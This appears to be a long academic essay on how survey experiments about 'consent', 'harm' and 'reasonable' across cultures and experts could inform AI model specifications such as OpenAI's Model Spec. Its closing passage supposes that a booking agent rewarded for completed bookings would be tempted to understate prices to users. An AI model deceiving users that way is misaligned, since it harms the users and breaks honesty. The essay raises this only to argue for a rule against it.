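| Amount with a standard built in | Reasonable notice | Whether individuals combine the usual and the ideal or follow only one | Ask the same people for the usual, ideal and reasonable amounts |
| Thick | Cruel | Whether people reject the description or the criticism | Ask what happened to the victim, then whether it was justified |
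| Dual character | Law, scientist | People who would answer yes in one sense and no in another | Offer "in one sense yes, but not truly" as an answer |
| Causal, with norms | Proximate cause | Whether people are reporting a contribution or assigning blame | Vary the rule and the physical contribution separately, and ask about blame too |
| Contested | Just punishment | Different values behind the same number | Ask people to apply the word from each stated point of view |
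| Technical | Recklessness | Guesses | Supply a definition and test whether people apply it as intended |

### Is "consent" ambiguous?

Sommers's comparison of Kevin's lie with his threat counts against the idea that everyone takes "consent" to mean bare agreement. It also counts against a simple account in which the word is ambiguous, with some participants thinking of bare agreement and others of valid permission. Suppose a fraction q think of bare agreement and rate Ann's consent at 100 in both stories, while the rest hold the canonical view and rate it at 0 in both. The mean would then be the same in both stories, 100q, but it was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat.

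An ambiguity could still produce these figures if the threat itself led more people to read "consent" as valid permission. To test this, a researcher could ask two questions about each story: "Did she say yes?" and "Did her yes give him permission to go ahead?" If the average consent rating fell between the answers to these questions, the researcher should check whether individuals gave intermediate ratings or each chose one of the two meanings.

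Consent doesn't seem to be a thick concept. Saying that someone consented to a tattoo neither praises nor criticises them, and people can consent to foolish things. Valid consent does change what others may do, but so does owning a house, and calling someone a homeowner doesn't praise or criticise them either.

Norms may enter less obviously, through the requirement that consent be free. Suppose the fasting man's brother says he will stop lending him money unless he fasts. People may see this as pressure only if they think the man has a right to the loans. In that case "free" would resemble "cause", since judgments about what the brother is allowed to do would affect judgments about what the man did. To test this, a researcher could vary whether the brother had promised the loans while keeping the man's need for money the same.

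The case for calling consent a dual character concept is weaker than it first appears. When people say, quite naturally, that the deceived man consented in one sense but didn't truly consent, they may only mean that his consent was defective. A dual character concept should also allow the opposite case, in which someone meets the normative criterion but not the descriptive one. The closest example might be an unconscious patient who never agreed to an operation but would have wanted it. Most people would probably say that she *would have* consented, not that she truly did. If an experiment confirmed this, it would suggest that consent in any sense requires actual agreement.

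On this evidence, consent is best treated as a single concept with several conditions. Vignettes suit such a concept fairly well because a researcher can vary one condition at a time.

### Why "harm" is harder

"Harm" resists the method more because it involves several of these difficulties at once, including one about evaluation. "The news will harm him, but you ought to tell him" makes sense, while "The news harmed him, but it wasn't bad for him in any way" is much harder to make sense of. This suggests that harm is a thick concept whose evaluative part concerns a person's welfare, and that moral disapproval is associated with harm but isn't part of the word's meaning. If so, some of the disapproval in ratings of harm comes from what people assume about a case. Researchers could test this by asking people how contradictory each sentence sounds.

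Harm also resembles "reasonable" because it needs a baseline. When an assistant says nothing about the tenant's deadline, people may compare her loss with what assistants usually do, what they ideally should do, or something in between. Tobia's method could help identify which comparison they make. One group would estimate how many of ten such deadlines an assistant usually mentions, and a second how many it ideally would. A third would say how many an assistant must mention for leaving out the rest not to count as harm. If the answers were four, ten and six, the baseline would look like a hybrid, though the researcher would again have to check whether individual respondents held it.

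Harming someone usually means causing the damage, so broken rules can also affect judgments of harm by affecting judgments of causation. Suppose two assistants fail to tell a tenant about the same deadline, and one of them has ignored its operator's instruction to mention deadlines. If people say that only this assistant harmed the tenant, they may be judging her loss against a higher baseline, treating the broken rule as its cause, or expressing disapproval. A rating of harm doesn't distinguish these explanations, so the researcher would also have to ask how well off the tenant should have been, what caused her loss, and whether the assistant did anything wrong.

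## Whose answers count: cultures, groups and experts

The results of even a survey that carefully separates loss, cause and blame depend on who answers it, and so far the respondents have mostly been Americans. Sommers's participants lived in the United States, and so did the 100 people whose ratings of AI prompts Li and colleagues analysed. People almost everywhere use the models that learn from specifications, and a reading of "consent" that people in Ohio agree on could fail to win agreement in Hanoi.

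In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan gave this problem its usual name, WEIRD, after the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies where psychologists find most of their participants. Most people do not come from such societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a warning against treating results from Europe and North America as facts about human judgment in general. Researchers' own backgrounds also affect which questions they think to ask. The experiments on consent vary what a person knows, how well they can think and whether anyone has threatened them. A researcher from a place where families usually make medical decisions together might also have varied whether the fasting man's family agreed.

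### Eleven countries, nine languages

The objection is a reason to test other populations, but it doesn't predict the results. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues ran such a test on the concept of law in *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?* (2021). They asked whether people outside the United States would also say that laws could not break certain principles, while admitting that actual laws do. They chose countries with varied languages and with both strong and weak rule of law.

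| Country | Language | Participants | Mean age | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Portuguese | 223 | 28 | Word of mouth |
| Cambodia | Khmer | 100 | 24 | Word of mouth |
| Colombia | Spanish | 263 | 22 | Course credit |
| Germany | German | 237 | 37 | Survey panel |
| India | Hindi | 275 | 33 | Survey panel |
| Lithuania | Lithuanian | 242 | 32 | Word of mouth |
| Netherlands | Dutch | 722 | 46 | Word of mouth and panel |
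| Poland | Polish | 271 | 29 | Word of mouth |
| Spain | Spanish | 289 | 43 | Survey panel |
| United Kingdom | English | 210 | 35 | Survey panel |
| United States | English | 222 | 37 | Survey panel |

Native speakers translated the statements, and the local researchers then translated them back into English aloud and compared them with the originals. The estimated probability that a participant endorsed a principle was 0.54 when the statements were about what laws are like and 0.81 when they were about what laws could be like. This gap appeared in all eleven countries. In 84 of the 88 combinations of country and principle, participants also tended to agree that laws could not break the principle, so the similarity across countries extended to the judgment itself.

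The size of the gap varied widely between countries. Across all of them, the change of wording multiplied the odds of endorsing a principle by about 3.7, but the factor was less than 1.6 in India and the United Kingdom and more than 7.5 in Brazil and Poland. These differences don't match the division between WEIRD and other societies, since the British results are closer to the Indian results than to the American ones.

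These differences may not be cultural. The Colombians were students aged about 22, while the Dutch were on average more than twice as old. About a third of all participants had studied law or were studying it, a higher share than in any country's general public. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two wordings sound within each country, but the comparison between Colombia and the Netherlands has no similar safeguard.

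### Does the word survive translation?

One question in the ten-country study of "reasonable" by Tobia and colleagues was mistranslated. It asked about unexpected costs on a $10,000 building contract, but the Lithuanian version asked for an answer in tens of thousands of dollars, and participants probably took it to be about building contracts in general. Their median estimates were $22,500 for the average overrun, $20,000 for a reasonable one and $10,000 for an ideal one. The reasonable amount still lay between the other two, as the theory predicts, so the mistranslated question counted as support for it. A pattern that recurs across languages is therefore poor evidence that the translations are right.

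The pattern failed only in India, where the data were also odd in other ways. The median Indian answer for the ideal percentage of schoolchildren who are bullied was higher than the median for the actual percentage. Hardly anyone would think more bullying is ideal, so confusion or carelessness seems more likely than a different concept of the reasonable. Both studies recruited their Indian participants through the same survey company, so it is hard to tell whether the results reflect India or that company's panel.

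No published experiment appears to have compared judgments of consent across cultures. The closest evidence concerns lies told before a contract. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska surveyed 832 German students and another 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States. In all the samples, participants were generally more willing to call a lie immoral than to say the deceived person should be entitled to cancel the contract. This fits Sommers's finding that people condemn a lie and still think the victim consented. But a right to cancel is a legal remedy, and someone could oppose it because courts need stable contracts, even if they think the deceived person didn't consent.

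Researchers have at least begun to compare how speakers of different languages use a related word, "lie". In *Lying Without Saying Something False?*, Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) asked Russian and English speakers whether a person can lie without stating anything they believe to be false. Researchers doing a similar study of consent would first have to choose which words to test. German has *Zustimmung*, a general word for agreement, and *Einwilligung*, which hospitals use for consent to treatment. The choice of word could affect the answers more than culture does. In Sommers's story about blackmail, English speakers rated Ann's "permission" 26 points higher than her "consent", so a translator who picked a word closer to "permission" might create an apparent national difference of that size. Translating back into English wouldn't reveal the problem if both German words came back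 as "consent". Testing several candidate words in each language would be safer.

"Harm" raises the same difficulty, since the Spanish *daño* covers a dented car as well as an injured driver. Existing surveys of harm do little to settle it. McGrath and Haslam's samples were American and Australian, and the Greek students in Piazza and colleagues' study rated pain and wellbeing, not "harm". Hannikainen and colleagues cite larger studies of moral judgment, including one by Edmond Awad and others in which 70,000 people in 42 countries judged personal and impersonal ways of harming people. Such studies can show which harmful acts people accept, but someone may accept an act and still call it harmful.

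Knobe argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly robust across demographic groups. Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich replied with studies that had found significant differences, and Knobe answered that even in those studies the similarities are more striking. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as a difference. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two countries rate the fasting man's consent, with means of 70 and 65 and a standard deviation of 30 in both. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the gap is highly statistically significant, yet most people in both countries may think that he consented. A specification's author has more reason to worry if most people in one country think he consented and most people in the other think he didn't.

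### What an average hides

A pooled average can hide such a gap, as the mean of 49 in Sommers's HIV story hid opposed views. The standard deviation shows the split, since it is 0 if everyone answers 50, but 50 if half answer 0 and half answer 100. Such divisions are common on questions that philosophers dispute, and *Self-Deception* gives another example in the competing intuitions about what it is to deceive oneself.

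Between these extremes, the standard deviation shows how much people disagree but not who disagrees with whom. For that, we can square it to get the variance and divide the variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' means

The overall mean and standard deviation of survey ratings don't show whether disagreement lies mainly between countries or within them. Suppose researchers survey equal numbers of people in two countries, where the mean ratings of consent are 70 and 30 and the standard deviation within each country is 20. The overall mean is 50 and each country's mean lies 20 points from it, so the total variance is 20² + 20² = 800 and the overall standard deviation is about 28. Half of the variance lies between the countries, so a separate rule for each would remove much of the disagreement. If the means were instead 52 and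 48, and the standard deviation within each country were about 28, the overall figures would be nearly the same, but separate rules would remove almost none of the disagreement.

Ratings of AI prompts look more like the second pair, at least among Americans, because personal traits explained little of the variation in Li and colleagues' data. Nobody knows whether nationality would explain more.

### Combining divided answers

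If the public is divided, whoever writes a specification has to turn the answers into one instruction or several. Suppose 90% of people in one country say that the fasting man consented, compared with 60% in another and 20% in a third.

The mean of the three countries is 57%, a narrow yes. But if the third country has five times the population of each of the others, and every person counts equally, the figure is 36%. Counting users instead of inhabitants would give another result and favour countries where more people can afford the product. A mean of ratings can also let a few people who feel strongly outweigh many who don't. If 60% of people rate the man's consent at 70 and the rest rate it at 10, the mean is 46, although most people put it well above the middle of the scale.

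A majority vote avoids this problem but can produce contradictory rules. Suppose everyone agrees that consent requires being both free and well enough informed. A third of people think that the man was both, a third that he was free but not informed, and a third that he was informed but not free. Two thirds then say that he was free and two thirds that he was informed, but only one third say that he consented. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. An author who writes a rule for each condition by majority vote will conclude that the man consented, although most people think he didn't. Majority rule also doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does. If 55% of people think that a click counts as consent to deleting files, the other 45% may lose files they never meant to give up.

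Separate rules for different countries or groups preserve differences that a vote overrides. They work only if the model can identify the relevant group, and Claude usually can't verify whom it is talking to. A user's language is a weak clue, since Spanish speakers in Bogotá and Madrid may disagree. Some requests also involve two groups. If a user in one country asks for help publishing a photograph of someone in another, the survey doesn't determine whose standard of consent applies. A woman who rejects her country's majority view of consent could also reasonably object, on moral grounds, to a model that applied it to her because of where she lives.

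The remaining option is a rule that everyone can accept. Tobia and colleagues describe such a theory by the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who holds that reasonableness should reflect terms that all can accept as free and equal persons. The crudest version of this rule would treat someone as consenting only if every group agrees that they are, and an act as harmful if any group considers it harmful. Both conditions would make a model more cautious. The strictest group could overrule all the others, and users in other groups would get refusals that nobody around them could explain.

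People can accept the same rule without sharing the concept behind it. Someone who thinks a deceived man consented and someone who thinks he didn't could both accept an instruction to correct his false belief before relying on his agreement. We can't expect to find such a rule for every case, since telling the truth doesn't help a person under threat. But where one exists, it has fewer drawbacks than the alternatives, and researchers can look for it by asking people which instructions they could accept, as well as how they use the word "consent".

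### The argument for asking experts

All of this assumes that the public is the right group to ask. Himma and another legal philosopher, Felipe Jiménez, deny it for questions about law, though for different reasons. Himma's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone competent in a language can apply its words in easy cases, where a word clearly fits or clearly doesn't.
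2. Theorists disagree about hard cases, at the edge of a concept.
3. Settling a hard case means working out the assumptions behind people's usage, partly by reasoning about hypothetical situations.
4. Training in law or philosophy teaches this skill, and most people lack it.
5. So when experts and laypeople disagree about a hard case, the lay answer is irrelevant.

Jiménez's argument for studying officials rests more on their authority than on their skill. Legal systems consist partly of what officials believe and do, so judges and other officials help determine what "consent" or "proximate cause" means in law, while ordinary people's beliefs do not. Someone who wants to know the legal concept should therefore study officials.

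Flanagan disputes Himma's claim about training, since psychologists have found that reasoning about hypothetical situations is an ordinary ability that emerges in childhood. Flanagan also doubts that agreement among legal philosophers is a sign of accuracy. We usually defer to academics because their expertise helps to predict things, but expertise about a basic category such as law or knowledge doesn't obviously do this. Philosophers may agree because their teachers trained them to, or because students with other intuitions chose another career.

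When Jaeger tried out the negligence cases on a law and economics class at Vanderbilt University, the students almost unanimously judged the companies by whether the precaution was worth its cost, which had no significant effect on laypeople's judgments. The students' training had apparently given them a different concept of reasonable care, and it isn't the right one just because they agreed on it.

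Jiménez's argument is harder to apply when courts leave the meaning of a legal term to the jury. Güver and Kneer quote an American judge in a sexual misconduct trial who declined to define consent and said that "the jury will decide what consent means to them". The judge used official authority to adopt the ordinary concept of consent, whatever it was.

It is also unclear who the experts are. Many legal philosophers never attended law school, and practising lawyers can do their job well without any view about the nature of law. Treating officials as the experts looks circular if the concept in question is law itself, because we need that concept to decide who counts as an official. The candidates also disagree with each other. In separate surveys, 40% of philosophers and 74% of American law professors endorsed legal positivism, roughly the view that what the law is doesn't depend on its moral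 merit. Law professors are also divided on what "reasonable" means. In a survey of more than 600 of them, 84% thought custom should inform legal judgments of what is reasonable, 70% thought goodness or fairness should, and 40% thought efficiency should.

### Judges and the mayor's highway

Experts would still be worth asking if training protected them from irrelevant influences. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde tested whether it does in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (2017), giving 36 professional French judges both versions of Knobe's story about the chairman. The judges averaged almost 17 years' experience, but 86% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and only 11% said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe had found a similar pattern among visitors to a Manhattan park.

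Another 32 judges read the story of the mayor's highway. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment averaged 3.3 when the animals would only be disturbed and 5.2 when they would die. The standard deviation was about 1.75 in both groups, so the effect is large (a *d* of 1.06). With so few judges, however, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 0.6 to 3.1 points. Only about a third of the invited judges took part.

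The wording may also have affected the answers. In the milder version, everything returns to normal once the highway is finished. A judge might have disagreed that the mayor "intentionally harmed" the environment because temporary disturbance didn't seem like harm, rather than because the mayor's state of mind seemed different. *Not as Bad as Painted?* (2020) offers another explanation, which is that the severity effect may be a form of the effect Knobe found and may be compatible with certain legal criteria for intention.

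Later work gives more support to the similarity between judges and laypeople than to the effect of severity. In *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, Strohmaier and Kneer ran five experiments with 1,446 participants and found only limited and inconsistent effects of severity. But both legal professionals and laypeople consistently judged that a company director of bad moral character had caused a harmful side effect more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than a director of good character. In the eleven-country study, the 762 law graduates also showed the same puzzling pattern as people without legal training, though somewhat more weakly.

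These results undermine the claim that legal training removes such influences. But some studies have found differences between experts and laypeople, for instance over intent, and lawyers give more weight than laypeople to the text of a rule.

### Experts on consent and harm

Jiménez's argument applies awkwardly to a specification, which isn't law. The closest equivalent to an official is the developer, whose staff write the document and decide what counts as following it. By that reasoning, "consent" in Anthropic's constitution means whatever Anthropic uses it to mean. But Askell and colleagues left the word undefined and expect Claude to rely on human concepts, which is closer to what the judge did in leaving the word's meaning to the jury.

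Himma's argument transfers more easily, because hard cases require skill. But expertise in consent is specific to a field. A surgeon knows what patients tend to misunderstand, a lawyer knows how courts treat fraud, and someone who works with victims of domestic abuse may recognise pressure that the other two would miss. Each also brings the standards of a profession. A surgeon's standard of informed consent suits an operation, but a model that applied it to every request would check that users understood the risks of even trivial changes, such as changing a font.

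Predicting what will happen to someone is a different task from deciding whether it counts as harm. A doctor can say far better than the public what ten days without food would do to a man with diabetes, so a survey on that point would be no use. In the case of the tenant whose assistant stayed silent, a housing lawyer can establish that she lost her deposit and that a competent adviser would have warned her, but has no special authority over whether the loss should count as harm or as a missed benefit. Experts can still improve the public's answers by supplying facts and pointing out distinctions missing from the questionnaire. If people change their minds after hearing an expert's reasons, the author learns something that neither group's first answers would have revealed.

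## From survey results to the text of a specification

Even if the public and the experts agreed about what "consent" means, a developer would still have to decide whether a model should act on that meaning. Survey results show how people use a word, but the developer needs a reason to make the model follow that usage. David Hume complained that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. A specification's author does the same by copying a majority's answers into the text without giving a reason.

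For more than two centuries, English law presumed that a wife had consented to sex with her husband by marrying him, and the House of Lords rejected the presumption only in 1991. A careful survey in 1750 might have found that most people thought of consent this way. That result could have passed the tests of repeatability, validity and agreement without giving anyone a good reason to follow it.

### Should rules follow the public?

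Some legal theorists want the law to track ordinary moral judgments. Sommers sets out two arguments that Paul Robinson and Joshua Kleinfeld make for this. One is that a community governs itself only if it can recognise its own norms in its laws. The other is that people are less willing to obey laws that strike them as unfair. Both arguments have some force for AI. The people who write specifications are unelected, and using the public's concepts is one way to avoid imposing their own. Users who find a model's definition of consent absurd may turn off its confirmation requests or switch to a model with fewer of them.

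Robinson doesn't require people to agree about every case, as long as they rank cases in much the same order. Sommers grants that judgments of consent seem to meet this condition. People think threats and drunkenness undermine consent more than lies do, and that lies about the act itself undermine it more than other lies. This ranking may be more useful to a developer than any cut-off point, because a model can take more care in cases where people think consent is more undermined, wherever the cut-off is.

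Even so, Sommers declines to recommend that the law adopt the ordinary concept. A sizeable minority of participants rejected it, and majorities can be wrong anyway. The concept also leaves out individual priorities, although consent is supposed to protect people with unusual ones, such as a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a lifesaving blood transfusion. Similarly, a vegetarian might approve an AI agent's order of soup because the restaurant's website falsely describes the stock as meat-free. Many people might say she consented because she agreed to soup and received it, even though the stock was what mattered to her.

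Sommers concludes that survey data can't settle what the rules should be. Choosing the rules requires an argument about what consent is for, and the answer may differ between a police search, an advertisement, a medical trial and a sexual encounter. Once someone has chosen a rule, the data show where the public is likely to misunderstand it.

### Correcting the concept or replacing the word

Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of a concept *conceptual engineering*. A conceptual engineer asks what we need a concept to do and which version of it would do that best. In a specification for agents, we need "consent" mainly to settle whether the agent may do something that affects the user. A demanding version causes little inconvenience there, because the agent can usually ask again in a few seconds. If criminal law used the same version, someone could go to prison for a lie. A developer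 could therefore use something close to the canonical view for permissions without thinking that courts should use it for every crime.

Getting readers to apply the correction is harder. When Mott and Solomon gave mock jurors legal definitions of "knowingly" and "recklessly", the definitions barely affected their answers. A developer can train a model on many examples of the corrected usage, but the model is also trained on grades from people who may keep using "consent" as they always have.

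An author can avoid this by stipulating a new term that has no everyday meaning. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does this for agents. It requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand, and suggests recording it in a form with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope must include a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new one. A model can check a price against a maximum cost without any theory of consent. But the form also has a free-text field, where users will write ordinary words with all their ambiguities.

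Surveys remain useful to an author who corrects or replaces the ordinary concept. If most people think that someone who was lied to about price has still consented, an author who disagrees knows that the word "consent" won't convey the intended rule and that the text has to mention price.

### Teaching by precedent

Judges usually work out what a word covers by comparing new cases with old ones, rather than defining it once and for all. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo proposes that AI developers do something similar. Caputo asks what a model has been told to do when it is told to be "just". At present the model falls back on a general sense of the word from its training data, which makes its behaviour in a new situation hard to predict. Caputo wants to supplement each principle with human decisions about particular cases, drawn from varied contexts and cultures.

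Some machine-learning researchers already do this and call it case-based reasoning. They start with a few cases, and experts identify features that might matter, such as the age of someone using a website. A language model then writes variants of the cases that differ in those features, and people decide what should happen in each. If their decisions change when the user turns 18, a model trained on those decisions may learn that the difference between minors and adults matters and apply it to other cases.

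This is nearly a vignette experiment, except that an experimenter would infer a concept from the answers, while a developer can keep them as precedents and leave the concept unstated. This helps when people disagree about principles. Two people may both say that an agent shouldn't delete files based on a misleading prompt, one because the user never consented and the other because a careful assistant would have checked. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*, meaning that people agree on the outcome but not on the reasons for it.

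Precedents are hard to apply because any two cases are alike in countless ways. A precedent about deleted files might apply to all deletions, to all misleading prompts or only to the folder in that case, and a model has to infer which. Caputo objects that experts currently choose the relevant features, which excludes anyone who would have chosen others. Caputo proposes instead that members of the public choose principles, a language model write borderline cases for those principles, and the same people decide the cases, with the option of giving reasons. Caputo has not tested this proposal and says it needs experiments.

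Vignette experiments could supply part of what is missing, since they estimate how much each feature of a case changes people's verdicts. A developer could attach that finding to a precedent and tell the model that the verdict in the file case depended on the false prompt, not the type of file. The developer would also need a way to withdraw a bad precedent, much as Congress can pass a law to override a court's reading of a statute.

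OpenAI's Spec already contains a small body of precedents in its examples. OpenAI's 2026 account of how it writes the Spec compares the document's role to that of a constitution together with case law. It describes the examples as short prompts, often close to a decision boundary, that usually come with a compliant and a non-compliant answer. OpenAI keeps them few and tries to leave out irrelevant complications, as a good vignette writer does. But most of these examples keep the request the same and change the answer, which teaches a model how to respond to that request. To show where a concept stops applying, an author also needs pairs in which a slight change to the request changes the right answer. One such pair in the Spec is about shoplifting. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with it, but should tell a shop owner which common methods to look out for.

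### What laboratories have asked the public

Developers have also asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result, an experiment it called Collective Constitutional AI. Caputo criticises the method as majoritarian because it selected the principles that most voters favoured. Votes on general principles also reveal little about how voters interpret the words in them. Two people can vote for a principle against causing harm and still disagree about whether an advertisement harms the café across the street.

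For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices.

Participants did not have to read the Spec. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec's text. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

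The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, so it doesn't mean that 80% of people support the Spec. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the text. Its rankings might therefore match participants' rankings even where the Spec gives no guidance. Researchers could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec and seeing how far agreement falls.

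OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and tested whether the ranker then agreed with participants more often. In the other, a researcher read the preferences and drafted changes. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to participants, so it can't be sure they would have endorsed them.

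The one change with publicly available wording is modest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, prints the old and new text. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text refers to content for an unspecified or broad audience and adds that the rule applies regardless of topic, politician or party. The October 2025 edition of the Spec contains nearly the same words as the new text.

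The requests OpenAI did not adopt are more informative. According to OwnYourAI and to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, and many wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and postponed the second until it had done more work on safeguards. In the October edition's example of the tailoring rule, a father of two daughters describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model is meant to offer general arguments without tailoring them to him, since otherwise anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

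Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a persuasive message to one willing voter may do no damage. A company that could send millions of such messages has to consider their combined effect, so OpenAI's refusal to follow the participants on this point is defensible. But it also shows that OpenAI treated the public's answers as advice and decided which of it to take.

### Criteria from −10 to 10

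A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides further data from the same participants to fill this gap. After ranking the four answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria that an answer might meet, each on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the model should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and a number further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

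In one prompt, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the answer to warn him about the legal risks and didn't want it to help him, even by legal means. Average ratings were also positive for stating a clear moral objection and for keeping a neutral tone that didn't scold him, though it is hard for one answer to do both.

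After removing unusable responses, Hitzig and colleagues had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The full dataset includes criteria that conflict with each other. A shorter "core" version keeps at most four highly rated criteria per prompt, none of which conflict. For the manager's question, the core version includes neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone, so someone who read only that version wouldn't know that the public wanted both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

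They also calculated a score for each answer. In the full version, a criterion that an answer meets contributes

m × n^(1/4)

where m is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest score that any answer could achieve. The fourth root limits the advantage of numbers. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10 also contributes 10, because nobody else saw it. Other formulas would give other scores, and Hitzig and colleagues invite people to try them.

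To test the scores, the project asked 982 people, 297 of them new participants, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs. As with ratings of harm, an average predicted the group's preferences much better than any one person's.

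A vignette experiment can isolate the effect of a single feature, but neither project does this. OpenAI's participants ranked answers that could differ in tone, length, content and opinion all at once, so their rankings don't show which difference mattered. CoVal's participants said how much they cared about individual features, but people can be wrong about what influences their judgments. An experimenter would write two answers to the manager that were identical except for the legal warning, and show each to a random half of the participants.

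OpenAI also asked what the model should say, rather than whether a word applies. Its results are therefore closer to an instruction, but they don't get all the way from "is" to "ought", because they still only report what people think a model should do.

### How readers apply a written rule

Once an instruction is written, someone has to apply it. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida found that people gave a rule's text more weight than its purpose. Participants saw a violation more often in a truck on a pedestal, which broke only the rule's text, than in a man swinging a chainsaw, who went against only its purpose.

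Hannikainen and colleagues followed this up across 15 countries in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022). Participants generally gave more weight to a rule's letter than to its spirit, but how much more varied widely by country, partly because moral opinions of the act affected verdicts more in some places than in others. Legal experts kept closer to the text than laypeople did. In a further experiment, participants had an incentive to reach the same verdict as a partner they couldn't talk to, and this pushed them towards the literal meaning. People who disagree about a rule's purpose can still see the same words and converge on them.

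Graders who never meet are in a similar position, since a developer wants them all to give the same verdict on an answer. If they behave like these participants, they will rely on the specification's wording, and any purpose its author left unstated will have less influence on their verdicts.

OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. In one example, a developer has set up the model as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The developer's instruction doesn't explicitly forbid answering, but the Spec considers the request contrary to its spirit and has the model steer the conversation back to cooking. However, an agent may not go beyond the agreed scope of its permissions, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

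Models don't all resolve ambiguity in the same way. In its own survey, OpenAI expected the ranker's reading of the Spec to depend on which model did the ranking. For example, the Spec's statement that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to several different rankings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this kind of ambiguity as a central obstacle to governing AI with written rules, and it tests two remedies from American law, both of which showed initial promise. One gives the model a strategy for interpretation, based on the canons that courts use to read statutes. The other rewrites a rule repeatedly until models apply it more consistently, much as an agency issues regulations to clarify a law.

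Consistency isn't enough, because models can agree on a reading the writer never intended. Whoever writes a clause on consent would have to compare the models' shared reading with the intended one, case by case. In 2026 OpenAI listed ambiguity that leads reasonable readers to different behaviour as one of the usual reasons for updating the Spec. It argued that ambiguity becomes a more serious problem as models grow more capable and act more on their own.

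### A van at the wrong price

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a removal van for Saturday. The firm's website quotes $300, the agent passes this on, and she approves the booking. On the payment page, the total is $520 because the firm has added compulsory charges it hadn't mentioned. She would have chosen another firm if she had known. May the agent pay?

A clause based on the ordinary concept might read:

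> The user's approval covers an action if the user was able to weigh the decision, nobody threatened them, and they knew what would be done and by whom. A false belief about anything else, such as the price, does not cancel the approval.

One based on the canonical view might read:

> The user's approval covers an action only if they gave it competently, freely and with knowledge of every fact that would have changed their decision. If you later discover such a fact, stop and ask again.

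| What happens | Ordinary clause | Canonical clause |
|---|---|---|
| The payment page shows $520 | The agent may pay | It must ask again, because she would have refused |
| The payment page shows $301 | It may pay | It may pay, unless one dollar would have changed her mind |
| The firm offers a small car instead of a van | It must ask again | It must ask again if she would have refused a car |
| The agent shows her $520 and she approves without reading | It may pay | Unclear: she had the information but didn't take it in |
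| The agent discovers the extra charges after paying | Her approval stands | Her approval was never valid, so it should tell her and try to cancel |

The ordinary clause's treatment of price is less well supported than it looks. Sommers's participants read two stories about surgery that contained the same lie about insurance, and they saw much less consent in one than in the other. The "by" test gives some support to treating price as a side matter here. We can say that the woman spent $520 by booking a van, but "she booked a van by spending $520" sounds odd, so the booking seems to be the more basic description of what she did. But if she had asked the agent to send a friend $300 and it sent $520, the amount would seem to be part of the act. Nobody appears to have tried the test on an agent's actions.

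The clause also needs a separate rule against misleading users about price. Under the clause, the user's approval would still count as consent even if the agent had known the true total and said $300 to get her to agree. People who think that a deceived person consented usually condemn the liar as well, so a specification that adopts their concept of consent must also prohibit the deception. Otherwise, an agent rewarded in training for completing bookings would have an incentive to understate the price.

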